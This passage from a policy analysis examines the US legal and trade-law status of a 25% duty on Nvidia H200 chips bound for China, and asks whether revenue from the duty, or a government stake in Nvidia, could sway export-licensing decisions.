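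In the invented market, the government's $12,500 a chip had the same effect on sales whatever anyone called it. Courts do need to know what kind of charge they are looking at, and they start from what the payer gets in return:

| Charge | What the payer gets | Example | May Washington charge it on exports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User fee | A government service | Anti-fraud stamps on tobacco packed for export | Yes, if the amount matches the service |
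| Licence fee | Permission | Fees on oil importers in the 1970s | Not in connection with an application to export dual-use goods |
| Tax | Nothing in particular | A charge on the value of cargo at American ports | No |

### Taxes on exports

The Export Clause of the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Its drafters feared that Northern states would tax exports at the expense of the South, so they barred Congress from taxing any exports.

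The distinction between a tax and a user fee comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. United States Shoe Corp* (1998). Under a 1986 law, anyone who moved commercial cargo through an American port paid 0.125% of its value towards dredging and other harbour work. United States Shoe paid the charge on its exports for April to June 1994 and then sued for a refund. The government argued that the charge was a user fee, and the Court unanimously rejected that argument.

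The justices relied on an 1876 case, *Pace v. Burgess*, about an anti-fraud stamp that tobacco exporters had to buy. The court had allowed that charge because it did not depend on the quantity or value of the tobacco. The harbour charge depended only on the cargo's value, and a cargo worth twice as much does not need twice as much dredging. The justices struck it down even though its rate was only a two-hundredth of the H200 rate. The ruling cost the federal budget about $250 million a year, according to Government Executive (1998).

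The H200 duty would fail the same test. It is a percentage of the chips' value, and on an approval for 75,000 chips declared at $20,000 each it would come to $375 million, far more than any plausible cost of reviewing the sale. The government also cannot present the duty as payment for testing the chips, because a private laboratory does the testing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration does not appear to have called the duty a user fee.

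Defenders of the duty have to argue that it is not a tax on exports. Importers owe it when the chips arrive, it might fall on some chips that stay in the United States, and it would not apply to any chip that an American factory made for China. The Supreme Court has also allowed general taxes that happen to fall on exporters, such as a tax on the net income of a company that mainly sold abroad.

Critics can answer that the domestic exemptions are so wide that perhaps only exported chips pay. Those chips would probably never enter the United States if BIS did not require testing there. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on the shipping documents and marine insurance of exported goods because those taxes burdened exporting as directly as a tax on the goods would.

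Even if some American users pay the duty, that may not help the government much. In a 1996 case brought by IBM, the Supreme Court held that the Export Clause bars any federal tax on goods in export transit, even one that applies generally. The constitutional question therefore probably depends on whether an H200 in an American laboratory is already on its way to China. The licence procedure suggests that it is, since the exporter names the Chinese recipient in its application.

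### Fees for licences

The Export Control Reform Act bans any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. No court appears to have interpreted the ban. The Congressional Research Service thinks "in connection with" arguably covers a charge under another statute, such as an import duty, if it relates to an export licence. The proclamation and the BIS rule came out within a day of each other and cover largely the same chips, which supports applying that reading to the chip duty. Defenders of the duty can again reply that it might apply to some chips that need no export licence and would not apply to American-made chips that do.

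They could also read the ban more narrowly, as covering charges for receiving, processing and considering an application but not for the permission itself. The duty would then be allowed, because exporters do not owe it on an application. An exporter that BIS turns down pays nothing, and neither does one that gets a licence and never uses it. It would be odd, though, for Congress to forbid a $500 filing fee and allow a payment of $375 million.

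The ban also makes it harder to defend a charge as a user fee. The main thing the government does for an H200 exporter is consider its application, which Congress requires BIS to do for free.

The 15% deal for the H20 in August 2025 had even less legal support. President Trump recalled asking for 20% before settling for 15%, according to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group. Nvidia's chief executive agreed on 6 August, and the Commerce Department approved the licences two days later. A BIS official pointed out that the licences did not list the payment as a condition, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US cut of chip export revenue to China raises legal questions* (2025).

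If the payments were voluntary, it is not clear that either ban would apply. The Tax Policy Center doubted that they were, since the companies may have had no other way to get their licences. Members of Congress cited both bans in a September 2025 letter (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025). Nvidia warned investors that the deal might "subject us to litigation" (Lee, 2025, *Does White House Stand Between Nvidia and $50 Billion?*).

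These rules would also make export licences harder to auction than import licences, because a winning bid is a payment for permission to export and is unrelated to the cost of any service. Congress would probably have to amend the 2018 Act before the government could sell chip licences as New Zealand sold import licences, and the courts might still strike down the sales under the Export Clause.

### Duties on imports

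Unlike the H20 payments, the H200 duty rests on a published legal instrument, Proclamation 11002. The proclamation invokes Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product once the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. In *FEA v. Algonquin SNG, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld licence fees that the president had imposed on imported oil under this power. According to Mahoney (1986), the court regarded a fee as no less acceptable than a quota for adjusting imports.

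Section 232 became more important to the administration on 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a law on emergency economic powers does not authorise tariffs. The court contrasted that law with Section 232, which does authorise them. The argument that succeeded against the emergency tariffs would therefore not work against the H200 duty. A challenger would have to show that this duty does not adjust imports.

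There is a good case that the duty does not really adjust imports. A duty normally reduces imports by making them more expensive, but this one exempts nearly every American use. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 without meaningfully paying it. The duty covers two bands of computing power, one of which runs only from 20,800 to 21,100 on BIS's scale. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* inferred that the target was H200s and MI325Xs passing through the country for testing. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the government may be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs".

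The duty also does little about the threat Commerce found, American dependence on foreign chips, because it taxes chips on their way from Taiwan to China. Commerce delivered its findings on 22 December 2025, two weeks after the president announced the 25% and four months after the H20 deal. It had not published the report by March 2026.

Defenders of the duty can argue that an exporter could avoid it by making its chips in the United States, which is the kind of change Section 232 tariffs are meant to encourage. Courts have also traditionally given presidents some leeway on tariffs. That leeway may have shrunk since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

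The government's legal position would be stronger if the duty covered more ordinary imports. Commerce owed the president an update on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July 2026, and he could then have narrowed the exemptions. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that by late August the department had not published the update and the data-centre exemption still stood. In September Lutnick said the administration was preparing a wider chip tariff, which companies that produce in the United States would not pay (Yonhap, *Lutnick*, 2026). If American data centres paid the same 25%, the H200 duty would look much more like import policy, but building AI systems in America would cost more.

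### Odd results of charging on the way in

An H200 imported from Taiwan enters duty-free if it is going to a data centre in Texas, but an identical chip going to Shenzhen faces a 25% duty. The importer declares the destination, and White & Case noted that the instructions did not specify what proof the importer would need. This difference in treatment also helps the constitutional case against the duty, since the Supreme Court's rulings protect goods from a tax imposed because their owner intends to export them.

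An H200 made in an American factory could go to China under the same relaxed review without any charge, because it would not be imported into the United States. Yet it would add as much to China's computing power as one made in Taiwan.

Importers may also have a lawful way to avoid the duty. A temporary import bond lets a company bring in goods for testing duty-free if it ships them out within a set time. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) suggested that H200 importers might be able to use one. The proclamation rules out refunds, but according to White & Case it leaves in force the chapter of the tariff schedule that contains these bonds.

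An exporter that tried this would soon need another licence from BIS. Officials could refuse it, but refusing because the exporter had not paid would give critics strong evidence that the duty was really a licence fee.

### Who could sue

Anyone challenging the duty in federal court would need standing, which usually means showing that the government's action harmed them. Nvidia has an obvious claim if it pays the duty, but little reason to bring one. Winning might recover about $600 million in duty from the quarter to October 2026, but it would also give BIS a reason to resume refusing licences, and Nvidia could then lose the sales.

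United States Shoe took no such risk, because it did not need a discretionary licence to export shoes. About 4,000 similar claims were pending at the Court of International Trade when the Supreme Court ruled. Nvidia has less to lose now that it has stopped shipping H200s to China, so a refund might look more attractive. But suing over the rate would hardly help it get permission to sell its Blackwell chips.

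Chinese buyers would struggle to show harm from the H200 duty, since a duty under a binding cap does not raise the price they pay. Few Americans pay more because of it either. Ordinary tariffs attract plaintiffs easily. In August 2026, 25 states sued over new duties of 10% or 12.5% on goods from 60 trading partners, arguing that families and small businesses paid the cost, and a group of small businesses had already sued (Xinhua's *25 U.S. states sue Trump administration over Section 301 tariffs* (2026)).

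The only known case about the chip payments began on 14 January 2026, the day the president signed the proclamation. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware for records of its agreements to pay the government a share of its chip sales. They alleged possible conflicts of interest and unlawful agreements (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). According to the Congressional Research Service, they relied on the ban on licence fees but did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement. Shareholders often use such records to prepare a claim against a company's directors, so even a successful suit might never produce a ruling on whether the Treasury may keep the money.

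By early December 2026, no reported case had put the legality of the 25% duty before a court. An Intel investor sued Lutnick, the Commerce Department and Intel's chief executive in Delaware in March 2026, but over the sale of 10% of Intel to the United States (Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026)). A shareholder sued Nvidia again in November 2026, alleging that the company had misled investors about Huang's conduct (Associated Press' *Nvidia and Jensen Huang face shareholder lawsuit* (2026)).

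Congress could answer the objections under both statutes by writing the duty into law and exempting it from the ban on licence fees. Mast's amendment to the defence bill, which would keep the duty, might persuade a court that Congress approved of it. But Congress cannot authorise a tax on exports, so the constitutional objection would remain.

### World trade rules

International trade law nearly reverses the American position, under which Congress may ration exports but not tax them. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, generally forbids member countries to restrict imports or exports through quotas and licences, but it exempts "duties, taxes or other charges". A country may therefore find it easier under the treaty to tax an export than to ration it. China's auctioned export quotas for raw materials broke the Article XI rule.

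Article VIII limits fees other than duties and taxes to roughly the cost of the services governments provide, much as American courts limit user fees on exports. The H200 charge is far above any such cost, but the article does not apply to import duties, so calling the charge an import duty helps Washington here too. A winning bid for a licence is harder to classify, because it is unrelated to the cost of a service but the bidder chooses the amount.

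On its face, Article XI covers both the American ceiling on H200s and Beijing's unpublished limits on importing them. Each government could invoke the treaty's exception for essential security interests. Washington could defend the ceiling that way more easily than the 25% charge, because to defend the charge it would have to explain how a payment to the Treasury makes the country safer.

### What a ban on licence fees is for

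BIS decided 37,943 licence applications in one year, covering $26.7 billion of exports, according to the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank. BIS officials had to judge the state of technology in fields from microbiology to ballistics. They also had to estimate how a refusal would affect an adversary and how lost sales would affect American research. Knowing how much an applicant would pay would not improve any of these judgements. The institute argues that licences should depend on security alone.

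Free applications also have practical advantages. A company that is unsure whether its product needs a licence is more likely to ask if asking is free. The average application covered about $700,000 of goods, so a large fixed fee would burden smaller exporters.

The ban also prevents Washington from collecting a potentially large source of revenue. If exports did not fall, a 25% charge on all $26.7 billion would raise about $6.7 billion a year, nearly three times as much as the H200 duty would at the pace of the quarter to October.

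But the ban covers only fees, and does not clearly prevent officials from approving a sale because the applicant has promised to invest in America or sold the government a stake. Enforcing the ban would also not have changed which Chinese companies BIS approved, since officials could have given the same buyers free licences. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could decide how far officials may consider revenue or ownership stakes in export control decisions, if the existing ban does not already settle this.

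The Tax Policy Center also worried that the H20 deal could let a company use political influence to win an exemption its competitors lacked. A fee ban enforced by the courts would prevent this. The H200 duty leaves room for it, because the commerce secretary can exempt further uses that he thinks would strengthen American supply chains.

A charge that met the user-fee test would be tiny by comparison. A fee of about $11 per approved chip would recover the 2026 enforcement budget and could pay for the kind of checks that New Matrix seems to have escaped. Congress would first have to lift its ban, at least for that purpose. Nearly all the quota rent would stay with Nvidia and its customers.

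## Whether governments come to depend on the revenue

A 25% charge gives officials a financial reason to approve an application, because every extra chip brings in money, whereas a fee that only covers the cost of checking the application does not. Critics of the chip deals fear that the US government will get used to the income and approve sales it would otherwise refuse. Other governments have grown attached to income from trade, and their record helps to show when this happens.

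### What counts as dependence

A government depends on revenue from permissions when that revenue changes which ones it grants. Suppose an official is deciding whether to let one more chip go to China. Let B be the country's gain from the sale, excluding the charge, let H be the harm the chip does, and let R be the extra revenue. If the official gives each dollar of revenue a weight of w, the official approves the sale when B + wR is greater than H. If w is zero, revenue doesn't affect the decision. The government becomes dependent when w is large enough to turn some refusals into approvals.

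In the invented market with one seller and a 25% levy, suppose each chip brings $5,000 of other benefits and does 5 cents more harm than the one before, so that the 100,000th does $5,000 of harm. Raising the cap by one chip at that point earns the Treasury $10,000, which is 25% of the $40,000 the seller gains in revenue. The seller receives $50,000 for the extra chip but loses $10,000 because the sale slightly lowers the price of all the others.

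| Weight on a dollar of revenue | Chips allowed | Treasury collects | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $1.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| 0.5 | 167,000 | $1.81 billion | $0.69 billion |
| 1 | 200,000 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | 233,000 | $2.14 billion | $1.36 billion |

An official who ignores the revenue would cap exports at 100,000 chips, and one who counts a dollar of revenue as equal to a dollar of harm, a weight of 1, would allow 200,000. Giving revenue some weight is defensible because the government could spend the money on defence. A weight above 1 is harder to defend, but an official whose own programme is funded by the income could be expected to use one. At a weight of 2, the cap rises to the number of chips the company would choose to sell without a cap.

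Several other things look like revenue dependence. A government that sells one batch of licences and then closes the scheme may raise a large sum, but it has no later licensing decisions for the money to influence. A company that depends on the sales will lobby for licences whether or not they are free, even if the Treasury does not depend on the revenue. A government can also use licences as bargaining tools, granting them in return for a rival's concessions on other issues. The H200 announcement followed a summit with Xi, so diplomacy could explain it even if the 25% had no influence on the decision.

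Governments are most likely to come to depend on the revenue when it is large enough to matter to somebody's budget and the law earmarks it for a particular programme. Dependence is also more likely when the agency that grants the permissions, or the people above it, benefit from the revenue, and when officials can raise more by approving more.

### Export taxes and farm quotas

Argentina meets most of these conditions. Its tax on exports of soybeans, its most valuable crop, reached 35% in 2007, and export duties supplied more than a tenth of federal tax revenue in 2008. Mauricio Macri scrapped the duties on wheat, maize and beef within days of becoming president in December 2015. In September 2018, with the peso collapsing and lenders demanding a smaller deficit, he put a duty back on all exports. President Javier Milei, who also wanted to abolish the duties, suspended them on grain in September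 2025, but only until exporters had registered $7 billion of sales, which took three days.

Revenue from export duties did not always lead Argentina to allow more exports. In 2006 the government temporarily banned most beef exports to hold down prices at home, and gave up the duty on them. A government that needs the money may still restrict trade if voters care enough about something else.

*Tax Revenue and (or?) Trade Liberalization* (2005), by Thomas Baunsgaard and Michael Keen of the International Monetary Fund, estimates how much of each dollar of lost trade taxes 111 countries recovered from other taxes over 25 years. High-income countries recovered the whole dollar, middle-income countries 45 to 60 cents, and low-income countries, which relied most on trade taxes, no more than about 30 cents. The study covers government budgets, not individual licences, but it suggests that governments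 depend on trade income mainly when they have trouble raising money elsewhere. The United States does not have that trouble, although its politicians may prefer a charge on foreign sales to a tax on voters.

Earmarking revenue can create dependence even in a rich country, because a sum that is small in the national budget may be most of one programme's budget. Japan's agriculture ministry buys most of the country's imported wheat and resells it to millers at a mark-up. In the years before the recent Pacific trade deals, the mark-up was about 17 yen a kilo, or about 85 billion yen a year on roughly 5 million tonnes. The money helps pay for support to Japanese wheat growers. South Korea similarly pays the mark-ups from some farm imports into a fund for stabilising farm prices.

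Japan nonetheless agreed in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact among Pacific countries, to cut the wheat mark-up by 45% over nine years. The earmark made the cut more expensive because Japan said it would keep supporting the growers.

Farm earmarks also discourage governments from expanding imports to raise revenue, because the extra imports would hurt the growers whom the money supports. A chip earmark might not have this safeguard. If Congress gave BIS a share of the 25% duty to pay for inspectors, the agency's budget would grow with every chip it approved. Even a small cost-recovery fee would create the same problem if BIS charged it on each approved chip. BIS could avoid this by charging the fee on each application, whatever the decision.

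Switzerland and New Zealand sold import licences, then loosened the limits and gave up the income. The bids that Joerin and Lengwiler report imply that the Swiss white wine auction raised between 8 million and 14 million francs in 1997. The lower figure assumes that every winner paid the lowest accepted bid, and the higher figure assumes that each winner paid its own bid. The same calculation for 2000 gives 3 million to 6 million francs. In New Zealand, the average bids that McAfee and colleagues collected imply receipts of very roughly NZ$70 million over four years.

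In both countries, a government that wanted more revenue would have kept the import limit tight, because the licences lost value as the limit loosened. With chips, a government would instead be tempted to raise the ceiling, since that would bring in more money, at least until the price fell too far. The Swiss and New Zealand governments resisted the temptation to keep limits tight, but it was weak. The Swiss wine auction supplied about 0.01 percent of federal revenue, which was around 50 billion francs in 2000.

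### What the chip charges have raised

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay 15% on the H20 and its AMD equivalent. The consultancy Oxford Economics estimated that the charge would raise at most about $1.5 billion, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Will Benefit Little from Chip 'Export Tax,' Economic Advisory Firm Says*. Adam Slater, lead economist at Oxford Economics, called this trivial compared with a budget deficit of over $2 trillion. The Tax Policy Center cited a Wall Street estimate of about $2 billion.

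Both forecasts were far too high. On the November 2025 earnings call, Colette Kress put H20 sales for the quarter at about $50 million. Nvidia would have paid $7.5 million if it had owed 15% on all of that, but it may have paid nothing. According to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026), Huang told lawmakers that before the 25% charge Nvidia had never paid the government a fee or a share of its revenue. It is unclear whether he was including the H20 deal, and neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the amounts paid under it.

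The H200 charge was also slow to produce money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April 2026 that no H200s had gone to China (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports*, 2026). Nvidia sold a few over the summer, but they brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, and the company wrote off $400 million of surplus H200 stock. The first large sales, worth $2.4 billion, came in the quarter to October.

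The only figure for actual receipts comes from Miles Taylor's newsletter article *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal* (2026). Taylor, a former Homeland Security official and a prominent critic of the president, found that the customs agency's trade statistics listed $955 million in duty assessed on this class of chips up to early November. He estimated that Nvidia's sales accounted for $600 million to $820 million of it. The table compares these sums with the roughly $5.2 trillion that the federal government collected in the year to September 2025.

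| Sum | Amount | Share of a year's federal revenue |
|---|---|---|
| H20 deal, higher forecast | $2 billion | 0.04% |
| H20 deal, 15% of one quarter's sales | Up to $7.5 million | 0.0001% |
| H200 duty, 25% of the quarter to October 2026 | $0.6 billion | 0.01% |
| H200 duty, total assessed to early November 2026 | $0.96 billion | 0.02% |
| 25% of the $100 billion a year that Huang says Nvidia left behind in China | $25 billion | 0.5% |

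The chip duty is far too small to matter to the federal budget as a whole. Taylor's figure for it, $955 million, is what the federal government takes in in under two hours. It is also only about half of 1% of the $200 billion in tariff revenue that customs officials announced after the increases of 2025, as Fox News reported, though much of that total came from emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court later struck down.

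The $25 billion a year in the last row would still be a small part of the federal budget, but it is more than twice what Congress gives the whole Commerce Department in a typical year. That would be large enough to attract defenders. The government could collect that much only by licensing much better chips in much larger numbers, and only if Beijing let them in.

### Import value or sale price

The 25% duty applies to a chip's value at import, as U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* confirms. American customs law normally bases that value on the price in the sale that brought the goods to the United States. For an H200, that may be a sale between two parts of Nvidia's supply chain, at a lower price than the Chinese customer pays. If an importer declared $15,000 for a chip that later sold for $25,000, the duty would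 be $3,750, or 15% of the sale price.

Taylor's figure of $955 million in duty, at a rate of 25%, implies that importers declared about $3.8 billion of chips, well above Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to October. Importers could still have declared low values, because the statistics may include AMD's chips, other companies' imports and H200s that Nvidia had imported but not yet sold.

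The same arithmetic casts more doubt on the report of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If all of them had passed through American customs, and nothing else had been charged the duty, their average declared value would have been about $6,400, far below the price of an H200. At $25,000 each, $3.8 billion covers only about 153,000 chips. Either most of the reported chips did not exist or had not been charged the duty, or importers declared very low values.

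Taylor writes that no one at the White House, the Commerce Department or the Treasury has published an account of the valuation. In nearly twelve hours of questions, he adds, lawmakers never asked Huang how much Nvidia had paid.

### Who gains from the money

Congress normally decides how to spend customs duties. The exception is a 1935 law that sets aside 30% of customs receipts for the Agriculture Department, which spends most of the money on school meals. On $955 million of chip duty, that comes to about $290 million. This earmark resembles the one that supports Japan's wheat growers, but the chip duty supplies a very small part of it, and the Agriculture Department has no say over chip licences.

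BIS has a say in whether sales are approved but gets none of the money. This rules out the simplest form of dependence, in which an agency approves sales to pay its own staff.

Taylor asks whether the revenue from the chip duty reached the Treasury. He notes that, according to Vice President JD Vance, the administration spent $300 million from a settlement with TikTok on the president's building projects in Washington. That is a reason to want an account of where the chip revenue went, but not evidence that officials diverted it.

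Nvidia also gave money for the president's new White House ballroom. Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the committees that write tax law, opened an investigation in a letter to Lutnick (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They wrote that Huang and Nvidia had directed at least $26 million to the president's personal priorities, such as the ballroom, before he approved the H200 sales. Taylor puts Nvidia's ballroom gift at $25 million and cites Senator Richard Blumenthal's claim that the company added $20 million of it about five weeks before the approval. Taylor also reports that the president held between $13 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025. Nvidia calls the gift charitable, and Huang testified that someone at the White House had asked for it and that it had nothing to do with the licences.

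If the payments influenced the decision, the problem was lobbying or a conflict of interest, and a free licence would have been just as vulnerable to either. The 25% charge may even have reduced the problem slightly, because it made the licence less valuable to Nvidia and its shareholders. Repealing the charge would therefore not address the senators' concern.

### Whether the income has changed any decisions

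Between August and December 2025 Washington went from charging 15% on the weaker H20 chip to charging 25% on the stronger H200. Officials were not protecting an established income, because the H20 deal had raised almost nothing by December. If money influenced the H200 decision, it was the hope of future income. Huang testified, in the passage Cameron quotes, that the president saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States", which could mean future income or a chance to sell more American products.

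According to BigGo Finance, Huang also told lawmakers that Nvidia would find it very difficult to make a profit if the charge were 50%. Nvidia has an interest in keeping the rate low, but if he was right, Washington could not raise much more money by increasing it. It would have to license more chips or better ones, which is what the critics fear. Huang's readiness to pay 25% on Blackwell sales as well shows that Nvidia would accept the price, but it is not evidence that officials want to allow those sales.

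The duty's exemptions are a better guide to how much officials care about the revenue, and they show that officials put cheap computing for American companies well ahead of it. Hsiao reported that $143.2 billion of processing units entered almost untouched by the duty in the first half of 2026. At 25%, the duty on them would have been $35.8 billion, about 37 times what it had raised by November. The government could not realistically have collected most of that, because the duty covers only a narrow class of chips and companies would have imported less if they had to pay. But even a tenth of it would have been nearly four times the sum Taylor found.

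The licence files that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published allow a more direct test, which nobody seems to have carried out. A government seeking revenue would approve H200s and reject the older H100s, which are not subject to the duty. About 300,000 of the approved chips were not H200s. If many of those were H100s, revenue probably did not guide the approvals. Finding no H100s among them would be consistent with a revenue motive, but it could also mean that exporters had not applied to sell any.

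BIS also approved only about a quarter of the chips exporters asked to sell. At an assumed value of $20,000 each, charges on the rest would have come to about $12.8 billion. BIS gave up far less than that, because the requests were inflated and Beijing was limiting imports. Still, an agency seeking revenue would have had little reason to refuse so many.

The tightening of November 2026 came in the month after the best quarter of licensed sales, but it does not show that officials would give up revenue for security, because it cost the Treasury almost nothing. Chips sent to data centres in third countries are subject to the 25% duty only if they pass through the United States. The new rules may even raise revenue, since they make licensed imports more attractive than renting abroad. BIS gave a security reason for the rules, and there is no sign that revenue played a part, but a government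 trying to protect its revenue could have written the same ones.

Congress has been more willing to lose the money. Republican chairmen Moolenaar and Mast called for export control legislation before the end of the year (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). Mast's amendment would keep the duty but end the existing licences for China. No programme relies on the income, so no group of beneficiaries has a reason to oppose him over its loss.

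### A government stake in Nvidia

A shareholding could give the government a much larger financial interest than the duty does. The federal government had acquired stakes in 41 companies, including Intel, during the president's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026). In early December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026), White House officials were urging serious consideration of a stake in Nvidia. The president had not taken the idea to the company, and no one had disclosed a size, price or timetable.

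Suppose the government owned 10% of Nvidia, and a decision to license better chips for China would add $10 billion a year to the company's profit. If investors value the company at 20 times its profit, its market value would rise by $200 billion, and the government's shares by $20 billion. That is about 20 times the total the chip duty had raised by November 2026, and most of the gain could appear on the day of the announcement. A refusal, a tougher inspection or a new rule on remote access would lower the value of the government's shares.

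The government could not spend the rise in value until it sold its shares, so the gain would not help the budget as the soybean duty helps Argentina's. But a president could point to it, and officials would know that a strict decision might reduce the value of a public asset by billions. The Tax Policy Center similarly warned about the H20 deal that a government in partnership with a company could make policy that benefits its partner at competitors' expense.

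Defenders of a stake could reply that the government already taxes Nvidia's profits at 21%, and nobody argues that this makes BIS lenient. But the tax applies to AMD at the same rate, so it gives the Treasury no reason to care which company makes a sale. With a stake in Nvidia alone, the Treasury would gain more from a licence for Nvidia than from an identical licence for AMD.
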